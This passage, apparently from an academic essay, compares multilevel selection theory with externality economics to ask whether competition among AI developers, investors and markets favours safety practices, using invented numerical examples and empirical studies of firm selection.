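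Care can last only if something renews the differences between developers. Breaking up A and B and shuffling their teams at random into many new developers wouldn't help, because F would fall to about 0.1 and bF to 0.3. Each new developer would have to draw mainly on careful teams or mainly on careless ones, which might happen when like-minded staff leave together. Models of splitting groups cover this possibility.

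Random mixing does less damage to cooperation if almost everyone already cooperates and groups last a long time between mixings. In Cohen and Eshel's model, a single defector's descendants then gradually fill its group and slow the group's growth. The defector ends up with fewer descendants than a cooperator in a group without defectors, so cooperation survives. The model has a second stable outcome, in which everyone defects and cooperation cannot get started.

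### The case for relabelling

The evolutionary side of this translation uses a game that the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane introduced to biologists in 1932 to study actions that are "socially valuable but individually disadvantageous". Bergstrom identifies it with the linear public goods game, which experimental economists have studied at length. For a group of N, the game is a prisoners' dilemma whenever b/N < c < b, which is exactly the range in which self-interest and welfare conflict.

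The algebra supports the relabelling claim too. The 0.02 in the example can be divided by levels of selection, by Hamilton's costs and benefits, or by private and external effects:

| Description | What works against care | What works in its favour | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multilevel selection | Selection within developers: −0.16 | Selection between developers: +0.18 | 0.02 |
| Kin selection | Cost to careful teams: −0.25 | Benefit of having more careful teams around: +0.27 | 0.02 |
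| Externalities | Cost minus a team's own part of its benefit: −0.175 | Benefit from other teams' care: +0.195 | 0.02 |

The externality row multiplies the private shortfall per careful team, 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, by the variance of 0.25. The remainder is the benefit that careful teams receive from one another beyond what careless teams receive from them. Anyone who has the figures for one row can calculate the other two.

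Gardner makes the same argument about the first two rows. He writes that kin selection and group selection divide the same covariance differently, so biologists' long quarrel over them was "largely over nothing". Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues have compared the Price equation to a footballer saying that a team wins by scoring more goals than the other side, because the equation is an identity. Gardner replies that this is useful to a child learning the game, and that the equation likewise defines what selection is. That is a good defence of the equation, but the relabelling claim is only that the equation predicts nothing new.

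Harré chose the Price equation for his study of firms because it consists only of covariances, so "no causal presumptions are needed". His basic version has the same two levels as the one above, with performance in place of care. For firms that use AI agents, he separates selection among people from selection among AI agents. He also adds cross terms, which measure whether people gain influence where AI agents perform well, and whether AI agents spread where people perform well. The cross terms follow from the same algebra if each unit is a pair of one person and one AI agent, and the pair's growth and performance are each the sum of its members'. An analyst could calculate all of these terms afterwards, however an industry's safety practices had changed.

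Harré derives his predictions from further assumptions. In his worked example, two players in a prisoners' dilemma face extra jail time that increases with each defection. Once the penalty exceeds a year, each does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. An economist would recognise this penalty as a fine. Harré then assumes that sets of rules spread among firms according to how far their benefits, minus enforcement costs, exceed the average. This evolutionary assumption goes well beyond the Price equation.

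Harré's evidence for such selection is thin. Amazon abandoned an automated scheduling system that gave workers back-to-back shifts, and he interprets this as selection against badly designed rules. He doesn't compare the growth of firms with and without such systems, and managers could equally have dropped the system because it had led to absences and protests.

### The growth rule that externality theory lacks

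Defenders of the distinct-predictions claim can reply that the translation works only because the example began with growth. Externality theory begins with payoffs, which Bergstrom links to growth by assuming that the type with the higher payoff reproduces faster. That assumption is easy to justify in biology, where payoffs are often offspring. But a team's payoff may be a bonus, prestige or a lighter workload, none of which necessarily brings it more staff.

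A different growth rule can reverse the result. Suppose the formula for w now describes how well each team performs, and managers still divide new staff among their own teams accordingly, but investors let A and B grow at the same rate whatever their records. Care again falls to 0.786 at A and 0.185 at B, but the two developers stay equally large, so the overall share drops from 0.500 to 0.485. The costs and benefits of care are the same as before, and the result reverses because capital no longer follows performance.

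Under static externality theory, teams calculate their own advantage, so they all stop keeping records at once and the careful share goes to zero rather than to 0.502 or 0.485. An economist can reproduce those two figures by assuming that teams copy instead of calculating and by adding the relevant growth rule, much as Han and colleagues did for whole developers. The combined model is then evolutionary, and its predictions differ because of the growth rule.

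This reply also creates a problem for the evolutionary side, because the Price equation, like externality theory, doesn't supply a growth rule. Anyone who claims that selection favours a safety practice has to find out whether teams and developers that adopt it gain staff, computing power or capital.

### Group selection where groups have no effect

A harder problem for the translation is that the Price equation can show selection between groups even when group members don't affect each other's fitness. In *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, Okasha and Otsuka consider a trait that affects only the individual that has it. Fast deer escape predators more often than slow deer, so a herd of fast deer does better than a herd of slow ones. The Price equation yields a positive term for selection between herds, although no deer benefits from the speed of the others.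 The biologist George Williams called such an advantage a "fortuitous group benefit".

The same thing happens with teams. Suppose that keeping records helps only the team that keeps them, so that w = 10 + z. A still grows faster than B because it contains more of the faster-growing teams. The Price equation therefore assigns 0.09 of the total selection of 0.25, or 36 percent, to selection between developers, even though belonging to A rather than B makes no difference to any team's growth.

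Contextual analysis, an alternative that many field studies use, avoids this mistake. It estimates by regression how growth depends on a team's own practice and on the share of careful teams in its developer, holding each constant while varying the other. It detects group selection only if the developer's share still matters after the team's own practice has been taken into account. The two methods compare as follows for three growth rules, with A and B as before and all amounts before division by average growth:

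| Growth rule | Price: within developers | Price: between developers | Contextual: own practice | Contextual: developer's share | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Care helps all colleagues: w = 10 − z + 3Z | −0.16 | +0.18 | −0.25 | +0.27 | 0.02 |
| Care helps only the careful team: w = 10 + z | +0.16 | +0.09 | +0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Careful teams gain at their colleagues' expense: w = 10 + z − Z | +0.16 | 0 | +0.25 | −0.09 | 0.16 |

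The bottom row shows a weakness of contextual analysis, which *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* (Kramer and Meunier, 2016) discusses as soft selection. Both developers grow at exactly 10, and managers only move staff from careless teams to careful ones. A careful team gains less at A because it shares the incoming staff with more careful teams. Contextual analysis counts this as group selection against care, although neither developer outgrows the other. Gardner's objection is more basic. The method explains the growth of individuals, so in his view it doesn't measure selection among groups at all.

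The contextual figures in the top row match those for kin selection in the earlier table. Kramer and Meunier note that the two methods are formally very similar, which suggests that switching to contextual analysis doesn't by itself break the equivalence. The switch does show that a sum can be correct even when its parts don't correspond to the causes.

Okasha and Otsuka conclude that the terms of the Price equation describe causes only if someone adds a hypothesis about what affects what. They compare reading causes from the equation alone to sorting a purse's contents into coins and notes and expecting that to show where the money came from.

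The same difficulty affects the division between selection and transmission. Suppose a fast-growing team takes in many recruits who never learn to keep records. Because growth and the loss of the practice then go together, the separate contributions of selection and transmission no longer add up to the total change. An analyst with a causal model could still say what would have happened without one or the other.

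For AI developers, the missing hypothesis would be that a team grows faster when its colleagues become more careful while its own practice stays the same. In principle, a researcher could test this by following teams whose colleagues changed their practices. Evidence that careful developers outgrow careless ones would not be enough, as the deer example shows.

Kramer and Meunier suggest that the multilevel description may represent causes better where the group succeeds first and its success determines that of its members. This seems to describe a company fairly well, since customers pay the developer and managers then divide the money among teams that have no income of their own. If so, this is a reason to prefer the multilevel row of the relabelling table to the kin selection row, even though the calculations agree. It is a weaker reason to prefer it to the externality row, because economists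 also treat revenue as going to firms.

### The equivalence debate in biology

Biologists who dispute the equivalence of kin and multilevel selection were still a minority in 2016, but a growing one, according to Kramer and Meunier. Martins and Nomura (2026), in *Beyond formal equivalence*, give a more detailed picture. They reviewed 94 studies of models of group or multilevel selection, 68 of which discuss equivalence in substance:

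| Position on equivalence | Studies |
| --- | --- |
| Depends on the case or the assumptions | 39 |
| Formally equivalent, but different as explanations | 14 |
| Equivalent, without further qualification | 12 |
| Not equivalent | 3 |

Martins and Nomura cite Okasha, among others, for the view that formal equivalence does not establish causal equivalence. They distinguish equivalence in mathematics, observable predictions and causal explanation, and find that three quarters of the 68 studies deal with more than one. Hardly anyone denies that translations exist, so the disagreement is mostly about what follows from them.

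The review counted papers rather than biologists, and its counts depend on how it chose those papers. The search ended in July 2025 and covered only titles and keywords. It also left out work on kin selection that never engages with group selection, where support for unqualified equivalence may well be stronger. One author classified all the papers, so we don't know how far another reader would have agreed. Still, 53 of the 68 studies take qualified positions, and moderate coding errors would not make those a minority.

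Even if biologists fully agreed that kin selection and multilevel selection are equivalent, that would not settle the dispute about AI developers. Both theories start from the growth of individuals and divide it differently. The relabelling claim also requires growth to be equivalent to payoffs, which depends on how investors and managers allocate resources.

### Counting new developers instead of team growth

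The translation uses the first sense of group fitness, the average success of a group's members. The second sense, the number of new groups a group produces, can give a different result. Suppose that during the first year, staff leave B to found two small developers with B's mix of careful and careless teams, while nobody leaves A to found a developer. The careful share of all teams still rises slightly, because the new developers are too small to reverse the increase. But the average careful share across developers falls from 0.5 to about 0.34, since three of the four developers now resemble B.

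Bourrat would expect the two counts to converge in the long run. The new developers will either grow until they affect the count of teams or remain unimportant. But investors could keep the counts from converging if they funded a small group of careless researchers and rejected an equally small group of careful ones.

The Price equation can accommodate the second sense if an analyst treats developers as the units and counts their successors as fitness. But the condition bF > c no longer follows, because the costs and benefits of keeping records do not determine how many new developers a company's former staff will found. Kramer and Meunier point out that the usual proof of equivalence covers only the first sense. It also requires every individual to belong to exactly one group, so a testing contractor that works for both A and B would not clearly fit.

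Burton Simon and colleagues go further, in work that Kramer and Meunier summarise. Groups split, merge and die out at different times, and Simon's team argues that kin selection and multilevel selection agree at most between one such event and the next. Over longer periods, they claim, kin selection cannot account for these events. Even if they are right, an economist could follow the same splits and closures by modelling the entry and failure of firms, but would need to know how often they happen and which practices the new developers take with them.

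## Which safety practices competition between developers can favour

Whether competition between developers favours a safety practice depends on who receives its benefit. When all ten teams in the earlier example work for one developer, careless teams outgrow careful ones, no matter how much everyone benefits from care. The same can happen among developers in one industry.

### Benefits that rivals share

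Suppose a practice costs the developer that adopts it c, brings that developer a benefit of x and brings each of its rivals a benefit of y. The developer is better off if x > c. If all developers are the same size and turn money into growth equally well, it outgrows its rivals only if x − c > y, or

x − y > c.

The difference x − y is the captured part of the benefit, which the developer receives and its rivals do not. A benefit that reaches all developers equally cancels out when they are compared, so competition works against a practice with only shared benefits if it costs the developer anything.

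For example, suppose a measure costs 10 and brings the world benefits of B = 300. Each of five developers receives 5 percent of those benefits, or 15. A developer that adopts the measure gains 15 − 10 = 5, so adopting it is in the developer's own interest. But each rival gains 15 without paying. If all five start at a size of 200 and each unit of gain adds a unit of size, the adopter grows to 205 and the others to 215. The adopter's share of the industry falls from 20 to 19.2 percent. After ten years at the same growth rates, the adopter would be 28 percent larger than at the start, but its share would have fallen to about 13 percent.

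The conflict doesn't depend on what the rivals do:

| | No rival adopts | All four rivals adopt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer adopts | Gains 5; each rival gains 15 | Gains 65; each rival gains 65 |
| Developer skips | Gains 0; each rival gains 0 | Gains 60; each rival gains 50 |

Adopting always makes the developer 5 richer and 10 worse off relative to each rival. A larger B would strengthen the manager's reason to adopt, but it would not change the loss of 10 relative to each rival.

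Chalub and Souza (2025) describe the general case in *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games*. Each of N players can put one unit into a pool, which is multiplied by r and divided equally. A contributor gets back r/N from their own unit, so a player who maximises their own payoff will contribute if r exceeds N. A player who doesn't contribute still ends up one unit ahead of those who do, so selection on payoffs tends to favour non-contributors whatever r is. In the example, 10 spent on the measure yields 75 for the five developers together, so r is 7.5 and N is 5. If eight developers divided the same 75, each would receive less than 10, and a self-interested developer would also skip the measure. The two accounts therefore disagree here only if the industry has few developers, as frontier AI does.

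The disagreement can disappear sooner if developers deal with each other in pairs. Another of Chalub and Souza's examples has two strategies, which we can call careful and careless. Two careful players earn 8 each, and two careless players earn 2 each. When a careful player meets a careless one, the careful player earns 4 and the careless one earns 5. A player therefore earns more by being careful, whatever the other player does. Yet in a population of one careful and one careless player, carelessness has a five-in-nine chance of taking over. With three players who each deal with both others, the payoffs imply that a careful player always earns more than a careless one, because its care helps it in two dealings while each rival benefits from only one of them.

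Selection can favour firms that don't maximise their profits, although economists have often assumed that selection and self-interest lead to the same behaviour. Milton Friedman argued that firms act as if they maximised profits because those that didn't have gone out of business. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that this argument can fail if firms have market power, because a firm may give up some profit, harm its profit-maximising competitors even more, and so become more likely to survive than they are. Biologists call such behaviour spite. A developer that skips the measure costing 10 acts in the same way, since it forgoes 5 and deprives each rival of 15.

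Schaffer's paper appeared in an economics journal, so the difference between profit and survival is not a discovery of multilevel selection theory. The example also involves only one level of selection, because it treats each developer as a single unit.

### The economist's reply

Robert Frank replies that contests over relative position themselves create externalities. In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (2005), he asks readers to choose between a 4,000-square-foot house where others have 6,000 and a 3,000-square-foot house where others have 2,000. Most people choose the smaller house, but most also prefer four weeks of holiday where others have six to two weeks where others have one. Rank matters more for some goods than for others, and people overspend on the goods for which it matters most. Frank argues that a government can tax this overspending without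 endorsing envy, just as it can charge for effluent without endorsing pollution.

Suppose the managers in the five-developer example also care about rank, and value each unit of lead over an average rival at λ. Adopting the measure is then worth 5 − 10λ to them, so they skip it if λ exceeds 0.5. An economist who knows λ can therefore predict, without appealing to evolution, that managers will reject a profitable safety measure.

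*Assume the Positional*, a comment on Frank's work, argues that various mechanisms reduce the waste from such contests and that Frank overstates the case for government action. These objections concern remedies and do not change the calculation.

The remaining difference is mostly in where λ, the concern for rank, comes from. Frank derives people's concern for rank from natural selection in the distant past, but a developer's managers may care about rank a lot or not at all. Selection among developers operates whether or not they care. If λ is above 0.5, managers skip the measure immediately. If λ is zero, they adopt it, and their developers then slowly lose share to developers that skipped it. Researchers could in principle tell these two patterns apart, although both end with less of the industry using the measure.

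Losing share matters only if something scarce goes to the developers that are ahead. A developer that grows by 2.5 percent while its rivals grow by 7.5 percent can survive indefinitely in an expanding market. It is less likely to survive if investors fund only the leaders, or if faster-growing rivals can outbid it for a limited supply of chips. Many biological models include this scarcity by keeping the population at a fixed size, but anyone modelling AI developers has to justify including it.

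The two accounts also imply different minimum charges. In the earlier example with B = 100, a charge of just over 5 was enough to make a profit-seeking manager adopt the measure. But the adopter would still lose ground unless the charge exceeded 10, because the measure cost 10 and the captured benefit was zero. The textbook charge of 95 is above both minimums, so the difference matters mainly to a regulator who sets the charge as low as possible.

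### Three kinds of safety practice

Safety practices differ in who benefits most from them. The practices below each cost 10, and the benefits are invented:

| Main beneficiary | Example | Benefit to adopter | Benefit to each rival | Adopter's net gain | Adopter's lead over each rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customers, who pay for it | Testing that a coding assistant doesn't delete users' files | 25 | 0 | +15 | +15 |
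| The whole industry | Outside audits that help prevent an incident and the strict regulation that would follow | 15 | 15 | +5 | −10 |
| Everyone | Testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon | 5 | 5 | −5 | −10 |

Both accounts predict that developers will invest in reliability if customers notice it and pay for it. Robert Frank illustrates the market logic with a table saw in an essay for The American Interest (2011). A blade guard costs an employer $50 a week and is worth $100 a week to the woodworker. If the employer refuses to install one, a rival can offer the woodworker a guarded saw and $75 a week less pay, leaving each of them $25 a week better off. Reliable AI models can spread in the same way, because a customer who values reliability at more than its cost can pay for it. How heavily customers penalise unreliable developers is an empirical question.

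Frank then explains why the market may still supply too few blade guards. Workers compete with each other for houses near good schools, so each hesitates to give up pay for safety, even if they would all prefer that everyone did. Similarly, a software company that fears being overtaken may buy the faster coding assistant, even though it would prefer that it and its competitors all used the safer one. Developers can then charge less extra for reliability, and both accounts predict less of it.

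The two accounts make different predictions about practices that protect the whole industry. The outside audits promised in the White House accord are a current example, to the extent that they prevent an incident that would harm every developer. The externality account predicts that a developer will pay for audits on its own if its share of the benefit exceeds the cost. The selection account predicts that a developer that pays will fall behind rivals that don't. If all developers pay, none falls behind, so on both accounts developers have a reason to want a rule that binds everyone.

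The two accounts disagree only in a limited range of cases. If each developer's share of the benefit were 8 instead of 15, both would predict that nobody pays. If customers or regulators imposed an extra penalty of 12 on the developer responsible for an incident, the benefit a developer captures by preventing one would exceed 10, and both would predict that developers pay.

Multilevel selection and externality economics both predict that developers will neglect safety practices that protect everyone, because a developer that adopts such a practice gets less benefit than it costs, and its rivals benefit just as much. Multilevel selection predicts no more neglect here than the simplest externality model does.

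A single practice can bring more than one kind of benefit, though. A developer that guards its models against theft protects its own product and also makes it harder for criminals to obtain a dangerous model. If the benefit to the developer covers the cost, competition can spread the practice, which also protects the public. Among practices that help prevent catastrophes, competition may therefore favour security more than tests that only reveal a danger.

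Schaffer's argument can also work in favour of safety. Suppose a certification costs a developer 10 and is worth 8 to it, but also makes customers suspicious of uncertified rivals, each of which loses 5. The developer ends up 2 worse off than before but 3 better off than each rival, so selection favours certification even though it is against the developer's static self-interest. The example requires managers who are willing to lose money at first, and the certificate may not measure anything important.

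### Why selection between worlds cannot help

The group that benefits from preventing a global catastrophe is the whole world, so selection between groups could favour prevention only if there were many worlds and the careless ones died out, leaving the careful ones.

The Gaia hypothesis, which James Lovelock and Lynn Margulis proposed in the 1970s, ran into the same difficulty. It held that living things regulate conditions on Earth and so keep the planet habitable. Doolittle (2025) recalls in *Darwinizing Gaia* that Richard Dawkins and most other Darwinians rejected it. The biosphere neither reproduces nor competes with other biospheres, so there was no population of biospheres for natural selection to act on. According to *Chance and purpose in the evolution of biospheres*, some critics came close to parody by imagining such populations, in which some biospheres failed.

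Doolittle now thinks that the Gaia hypothesis can be made Darwinian if survival counts as success alongside reproduction. All known life descends from a single ancestor, which once had competitors whose descendants died out. Its lineage may have lasted because of features such as the diversity of its species. Hermida and Okasha (2025), in *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*, accept that selection can work through survival alone, without reproduction or even competition, but they insist on a population whose members vary. Any competing lineages disappeared very early, before most of the features the hypothesis was meant to explain had emerged.

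The reply works even less well for AI, since there has never been a population of worlds with different AI industries. Hermida and Okasha add that selection can't be distinguished from luck in a single case. If a biased coin is flipped once and lands heads, we can't tell whether the bias made the difference. Similarly, a few decades without an AI catastrophe would not by themselves show that developers' precautions had prevented one.

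One world can still become safer. Some defenders of Gaia describe a "sequential selection" in which near-disasters repeatedly disturb a system until it reaches a stable state. Hermida and Okasha don't count this as Darwinian, and they use an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober to explain why. A school class may be good at music because every child had lessons, or because the school admitted only musical children. Natural selection is like selective admission, while a world that changes after a near-disaster is like a child who had lessons. A serious but survivable AI accident could change a world in this second way by leading governments to pass better laws. The externality account can easily accommodate this, since it allows people to revise their estimate of B.

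### Countries as groups

Countries are a more promising unit of selection than worlds because there are many countries. In *Human ultrasociality and the invisible hand*, Wilson and Gowdy (2015) treat history as cultural evolution at several levels, and argue that monogamous marriage spread because societies that adopted it did better in economic and military competition. Their general rule is that adaptation at any level requires selection at that level, and that selection at lower levels tends to undermine that adaptation. They apply this rule to problems as large as climate change. But they warn that groups with strong internal cooperation often compete destructively with each other.

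The distinction between captured and shared benefits also applies to countries. Imagine twenty equal countries and a measure against catastrophe that costs 10 and is worth 1,000 to humanity. A country that pays for the measure receives 50, so it gains by acting, whereas a developer that received only 5 would lose. Under the externality account, grouping people into countries therefore makes voluntary action more likely. But the other nineteen countries also receive 50 and pay nothing, so the country that acts still falls behind them. Rank may also matter more to governments than to managers because, as Frank points out, a country less well armed than its rival can lose its political independence.

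Selection between countries has a better chance of favouring practices that protect a national industry. Suppose the five developers in the first example are all in one country, and the audits benefit only those five, by preventing strict regulation there. The developer that pays for the audits gains 5, its domestic rivals gain 15 each, and foreign developers gain nothing. If there is one foreign country, with five developers of the same size, the paying developer's share of the world industry falls from 10 to 9.9 percent. With two such countries, its share rises from 6.67 to 6.69 percent, because the average gain across all 15 developers is only 4.3, less than its own gain of 5.

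This is multilevel selection in the proper sense, since the practice becomes less common within the country but more common worldwide. However, it requires more than 13 developers, of whom only five can share the benefit. These conditions are hard to meet because frontier development is concentrated in few countries. The advantage also depends on foreign developers not benefiting, so it doesn't extend to preventing a global catastrophe.

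### When groups compete mainly with their neighbours

Most models of group selection assume that each group competes equally with all the others. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2020), in *The cancellation effect at the group level*, examine what happens when competition is local. (Tan's cancellation effect is a different one, concerning a catastrophe that ruins everyone.) In biology, the idea was first applied to individuals. A cooperator surrounded by other cooperators receives more help but also faces stronger competitors. Akdeniz and van Veelen explain in the supplement to their working paper that if individuals help exactly those they compete with, costly cooperation cannot evolve, however large the benefit. The five developers that share a benefit of 75 are in that position.

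Their model arranges m groups of n individuals in a ring. At each step, one of three things happens. An individual may replace another in its group, with cooperators at a disadvantage because cooperating lowers their payoff by c. A group may copy itself, and groups with more cooperators do so more often because full cooperation adds b to a group's payoff. Or two individuals in neighbouring groups may trade places. In the global version, a group's copy is equally likely to replace any group. In the local version, it nearly always replaces one of the original group's two neighbours.

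When selection is weak and individuals are equally likely to die through individual and group replacement, cooperation spreads under global competition if

b/c > (1 − r₀)/r₀,

and under local competition if

b/c > (1 − r₀)/(r₀ − [r₀/m + (m − 1)r₁/m]).

Here r₀ measures how alike members of the same group are, relative to the whole population, and r₁ measures the same for members of neighbouring groups. As an illustration, with 50 groups, r₀ = 0.4 and r₁ = 0.2, the required ratio is 1.5 under global competition and about 3.1 under local competition. In the model itself, local competition tends to raise r₀, which offsets part of the difference, but Akdeniz and van Veelen prove that the required ratio is always higher under local competition if there are more than three groups. With two or three groups, every group is a neighbour of every other, so the required ratio is the same under both.

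Cooperation also becomes harder to sustain when groups are fewer or larger, or when individuals move between them more often. This seems unfavourable for an industry with a few large developers that hire each other's staff. However, the model's numbers don't apply directly to AI developers, because developers aren't arranged in a ring and a successful one rarely replaces a rival with a copy of itself.

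Local competition among AI developers would depend more on shared customers than on geography. If banks and hospitals buy only from careful developers, those developers compete mainly with each other. One of them can then grow largely at the expense of others that are just as careful, while careless developers keep the rest of the market. Demand from banks and hospitals still protects careful developers from careless competitors in that part of the market, but the developers' care does less to displace careless practices elsewhere.

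This affects how researchers should measure selection. A common method uses F alone to calculate how much a group must gain, relative to what an individual loses, for cooperation to spread. This assumes that every group competes equally with all the others. The assumption makes no difference with only two developers, such as A and B. In a larger industry it could, and a researcher would need data on each developer's safety practices and those of its closest competitors.

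## Whether market success and failure select developers by their safety practices

In the examples so far, safety practices affected growth by assumption. Whether they do among real developers is an empirical question. For the market to select developers by their safety practices, developers would have to differ in those practices, and the differences would have to change how fast they win customers, raise money or go out of business. Developers would also have to keep their practices long enough for the growth of some and the decline of others to change the mix of practices in the industry. Average testing time could then fall without any manager ordering a cut, as in the earlier example of two developers with different schedules.

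### Selection without intention

Alchian (1950) described this mechanism in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*. He argued that managers cannot maximise profit when each action could have a range of results, but firms that happen to make a profit survive whatever their managers intended. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where people will still be driving later, although none of the drivers could. If the stations move to another road, the remaining traffic will be on that road instead, even if no driver changes route.

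Alchian's prediction concerns the set of surviving firms, not the conduct of any one of them. Whether a firm survives depends on how it compares with its actual competitors. In a race, he writes, the fastest runner wins "even if all the competitors loaf". If every developer did poor testing, some would still succeed, and selection could not spread a better practice until a developer had tried it.

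Milton Friedman's 1953 argument, which Schaffer criticised, goes further and uses selection to justify treating firms as profit-maximisers. The essay *A Tale of Two Classics* calls this "naive adaptationism", which means assuming that a trait exists because selection favoured it. An evolutionist should test that explanation against others. For example, a safety practice may be common among developers because a law requires it or because the first developers happened to adopt it.

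Economists have since worked out when the argument holds. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) explains that losses could drive a firm out of the market by using up its retained earnings or by leading investors to refuse it more money. Neither process reliably favours the firm that maximises profits. Blume and Easley summarise work by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner, who found that a firm that maximises its owners' expected dividends keeps only limited reserves, so a run of losses can bankrupt it. A firm would have to follow different rules to maximise its chance of surviving.

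This distinction matters for safety because an accident can be both rare and ruinous. Suppose an industry has six developers of equal size. Three are careful and grow by 30 percent a year. The other three spend less on precautions and grow by 31 percent, but each has a 1 percent chance every year of an accident that destroys it. The careful developers do better on average, since 1.31 × 0.99 is about 1.297, slightly less than 1.30. Yet there is a 74 percent chance (0.99³⁰) that all three careless developers survive for ten years, and each would then be 8 percent larger than a careful rival, so an observer would see the careless developers winning.

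Investors could correct this if they priced the risk accurately. But Blume and Easley show that investors with mistaken beliefs can outlast better-informed ones when markets are incomplete, meaning that people cannot trade claims on every possible outcome. Optimists may bid up an asset's price so far that well-informed investors prefer to spend their money now rather than save it, which shrinks their share of total wealth. Markets are incomplete for AI because nobody can buy a dependable claim that pays out after a global catastrophe. If optimists fund a careless developer, its survival depends on how long their money lasts.

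### Firms as groups

Alchian and Friedman treat each firm as a single unit. Johnson, Price and Van Vugt (2013), in *Darwin's invisible hand*, object that a firm is a group of people. If firms struggle for survival as Darwin's organisms do, selection acts on groups and should favour employees who sacrifice their own interests for the firm. Yet the same Darwinian comparison is often used to support economic theory's assumption that individuals are self-interested. *Darwin's invisible hand* proposes multilevel selection to resolve this contradiction. On this account, people mostly pursue their own interests, but evolution has also given them traits that align those interests with the good of their firm or of society.

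Their summary of the paper, ProSocial World's *Darwin's Invisible Hand* (2013), lists predictions about how employees treat free riders, seek prestige, follow leaders and react to unfairness. It advises managers to work with these tendencies instead of settling for a compromise between the individual and the group. The blog Adam Smith's Lost Legacy criticized the paper in a 2013 post titled *Another Poor Darwinian Application*.

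Human psychology evolved over a much longer timescale than the one on which markets select firms. The predictions listed in the summary concern psychological traits that evolved among our ancestors, and Johnson and his co-authors accept that these traits helped individuals as well as groups. Employees would have them even if no firm had ever gone bankrupt. The theory could therefore be right about how employees behave and still explain little about which firms survive.

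An economist can also question the paradox. A firm can maximise its profits while its employees pursue their own interests, if pay, promotion and supervision make it worthwhile for them to do what the firm needs. Economic theory predicts selfish firms made up of selfish people and explains the employees' cooperation by contracts.

Doing what is best for the developer also doesn't reliably make AI safer. Loyal staff might report a flaw that would embarrass their developer, but they might equally work through the weekend to release a dangerous model before a rival does. Selection between developers favours whatever helps a developer grow, whether or not it is safe.

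### Measuring selection between firms

Nobody has yet measured market selection on safety practices with data comparable to what economists have on productivity, the output a firm gets from its workers and machines. Economists usually split the change in an industry's average productivity into the part due to changes within firms and the part due to market share shifting between firms. They interpret the second part as selection.

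Suppose one developer tests for six months and another of equal size tests for one month. A year later, the quicker one has 75 percent of the market and the other has cut its testing to four months, so the average weighted by market share has fallen from 3.5 months to 1.75. If we weight each developer's change by its average share over the year, 0.75 months of the fall came from changes within developers and 1.0 from selection, the shift in market share between them. The form of the Price equation that economists use for firms gives 0.5 and 1.25 instead, because it multiplies the shifts in share by the original testing times. Selection accounts for 57 or 71 percent of the same fall depending on the method, so small differences between studies mean little.

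Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, applied the first method to 36,144 manufacturing firms in four countries, mostly for the years 2000 to 2007. They then estimated how much of the variation in firms' sales growth goes with differences in productivity:

| Country | Firms | Productivity growth due to shifts between firms | Variation in sales growth linked to productivity |
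| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| France | 15,371 | 10% | 19% |
| Germany | 7,296 | −1% | 18% |
| United Kingdom | 10,428 | 6% | 14% |
| United States | 3,049 | 9% | 15% |

The percentages are medians across industries. Germany's negative figure means that employment there moved slightly towards less productive firms. Selection is weak in all four countries even though firms differ greatly in productivity. In a typical British industry, a firm one standard deviation above average produces more than three times as much per worker as a firm one standard deviation below.

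Almost all of the right-hand column, which looks more favourable to selection, reflects changes in productivity rather than its level. Firms grew faster when they had just become more productive, but hardly any faster for having long been more productive than their rivals. Dosi and his colleagues also expect most sources of error to make productivity look more important than it is. If safety practices worked in the same way, a developer that had always tested thoroughly would gain little in the market from doing so.

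Luna, Hiratuka and Haddad Netto (2016), in *Survival of the fittest or does size matter*, applied the Price equation to Brazilian manufacturing from 1996 to 2011 and to services from 1998. Shifts between firms mattered for productivity among firms with fewer than 100 employees, but contributed little among medium and large firms. The researchers suggest that small firms may be more exposed because they find it harder to borrow. They also warn that productivity changes within firms do not always reflect learning, since output per worker also rises when demand is strong and falls when machines stand idle. Dosi and his colleagues likewise found selection somewhat stronger among small and medium-sized firms. A large AI developer with plenty of capital is therefore probably among the firms that market selection affects least.

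Both studies follow only continuing firms, so they miss selection through entry and closure. *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, 2005) measures that selection for eleven simple products, including bread, ice, concrete and petrol, using 17,669 observations of American plants from five censuses. Productivity rose by 5.1 percent over an average five-year period. About 1.35 percentage points of this came from new plants replacing those that closed, and between 3.4 and 4.0 points came from improvement within surviving plants. Entry and closure accounted for roughly a quarter of the growth, so selection is considerably more important than the studies of continuing firms suggest.

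Foster and her co-authors could also separate efficiency from demand, because their data included physical quantities and prices as well as revenue. About 20 percent of plants closed within five years. A plant one standard deviation more efficient than average was 1.2 percentage points less likely to close. A plant with demand one standard deviation above average, meaning it sold more than others charging the same price, was 5 percentage points less likely to close. Markets therefore selected plants by profitability, which depended only partly on efficiency.

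Safety practices could likewise affect AI developers through both costs and demand. Testing raises a developer's costs, but customers who trust its models may buy more of them. If demand affects survival more than costs do, as it did among plants, a careful developer can survive with higher costs, but so can a careless one that has a famous product or reaches customers through software they already use. The study doesn't identify why some plants had stronger demand, and the causes may have had little to do with merit.

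### Competition without stronger selection

Firms in competitive markets tend to be more productive. In *Why is Productivity Correlated with Competition?*, Backus (2014) asked whether this is because competition eliminates less productive firms or because it makes managers improve their firms. He used census data on American ready-mixed concrete producers from 1982, 1987 and 1992. Concrete hardens in the truck, so plants compete only with others nearby, and the country contains hundreds of separate markets for the same product. About a third of plants disappeared between one census and the next, so there was ample opportunity for selection.

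If selection explained why plants in more competitive markets are more productive, tougher competition should mainly remove the least productive plants and leave the rest as they were. Backus compared the whole range of productivity across markets, and separately modelled each plant's decision to close. He found no evidence of stronger selection in more competitive markets. Plants seemed to become more productive in direct response to competition. A later version, Backus (2019), reached the same conclusion and mentioned specialisation and better management as possible reasons. Unproductive plants closed more often than productive ones, but competition did not widen this gap enough to explain the pattern.

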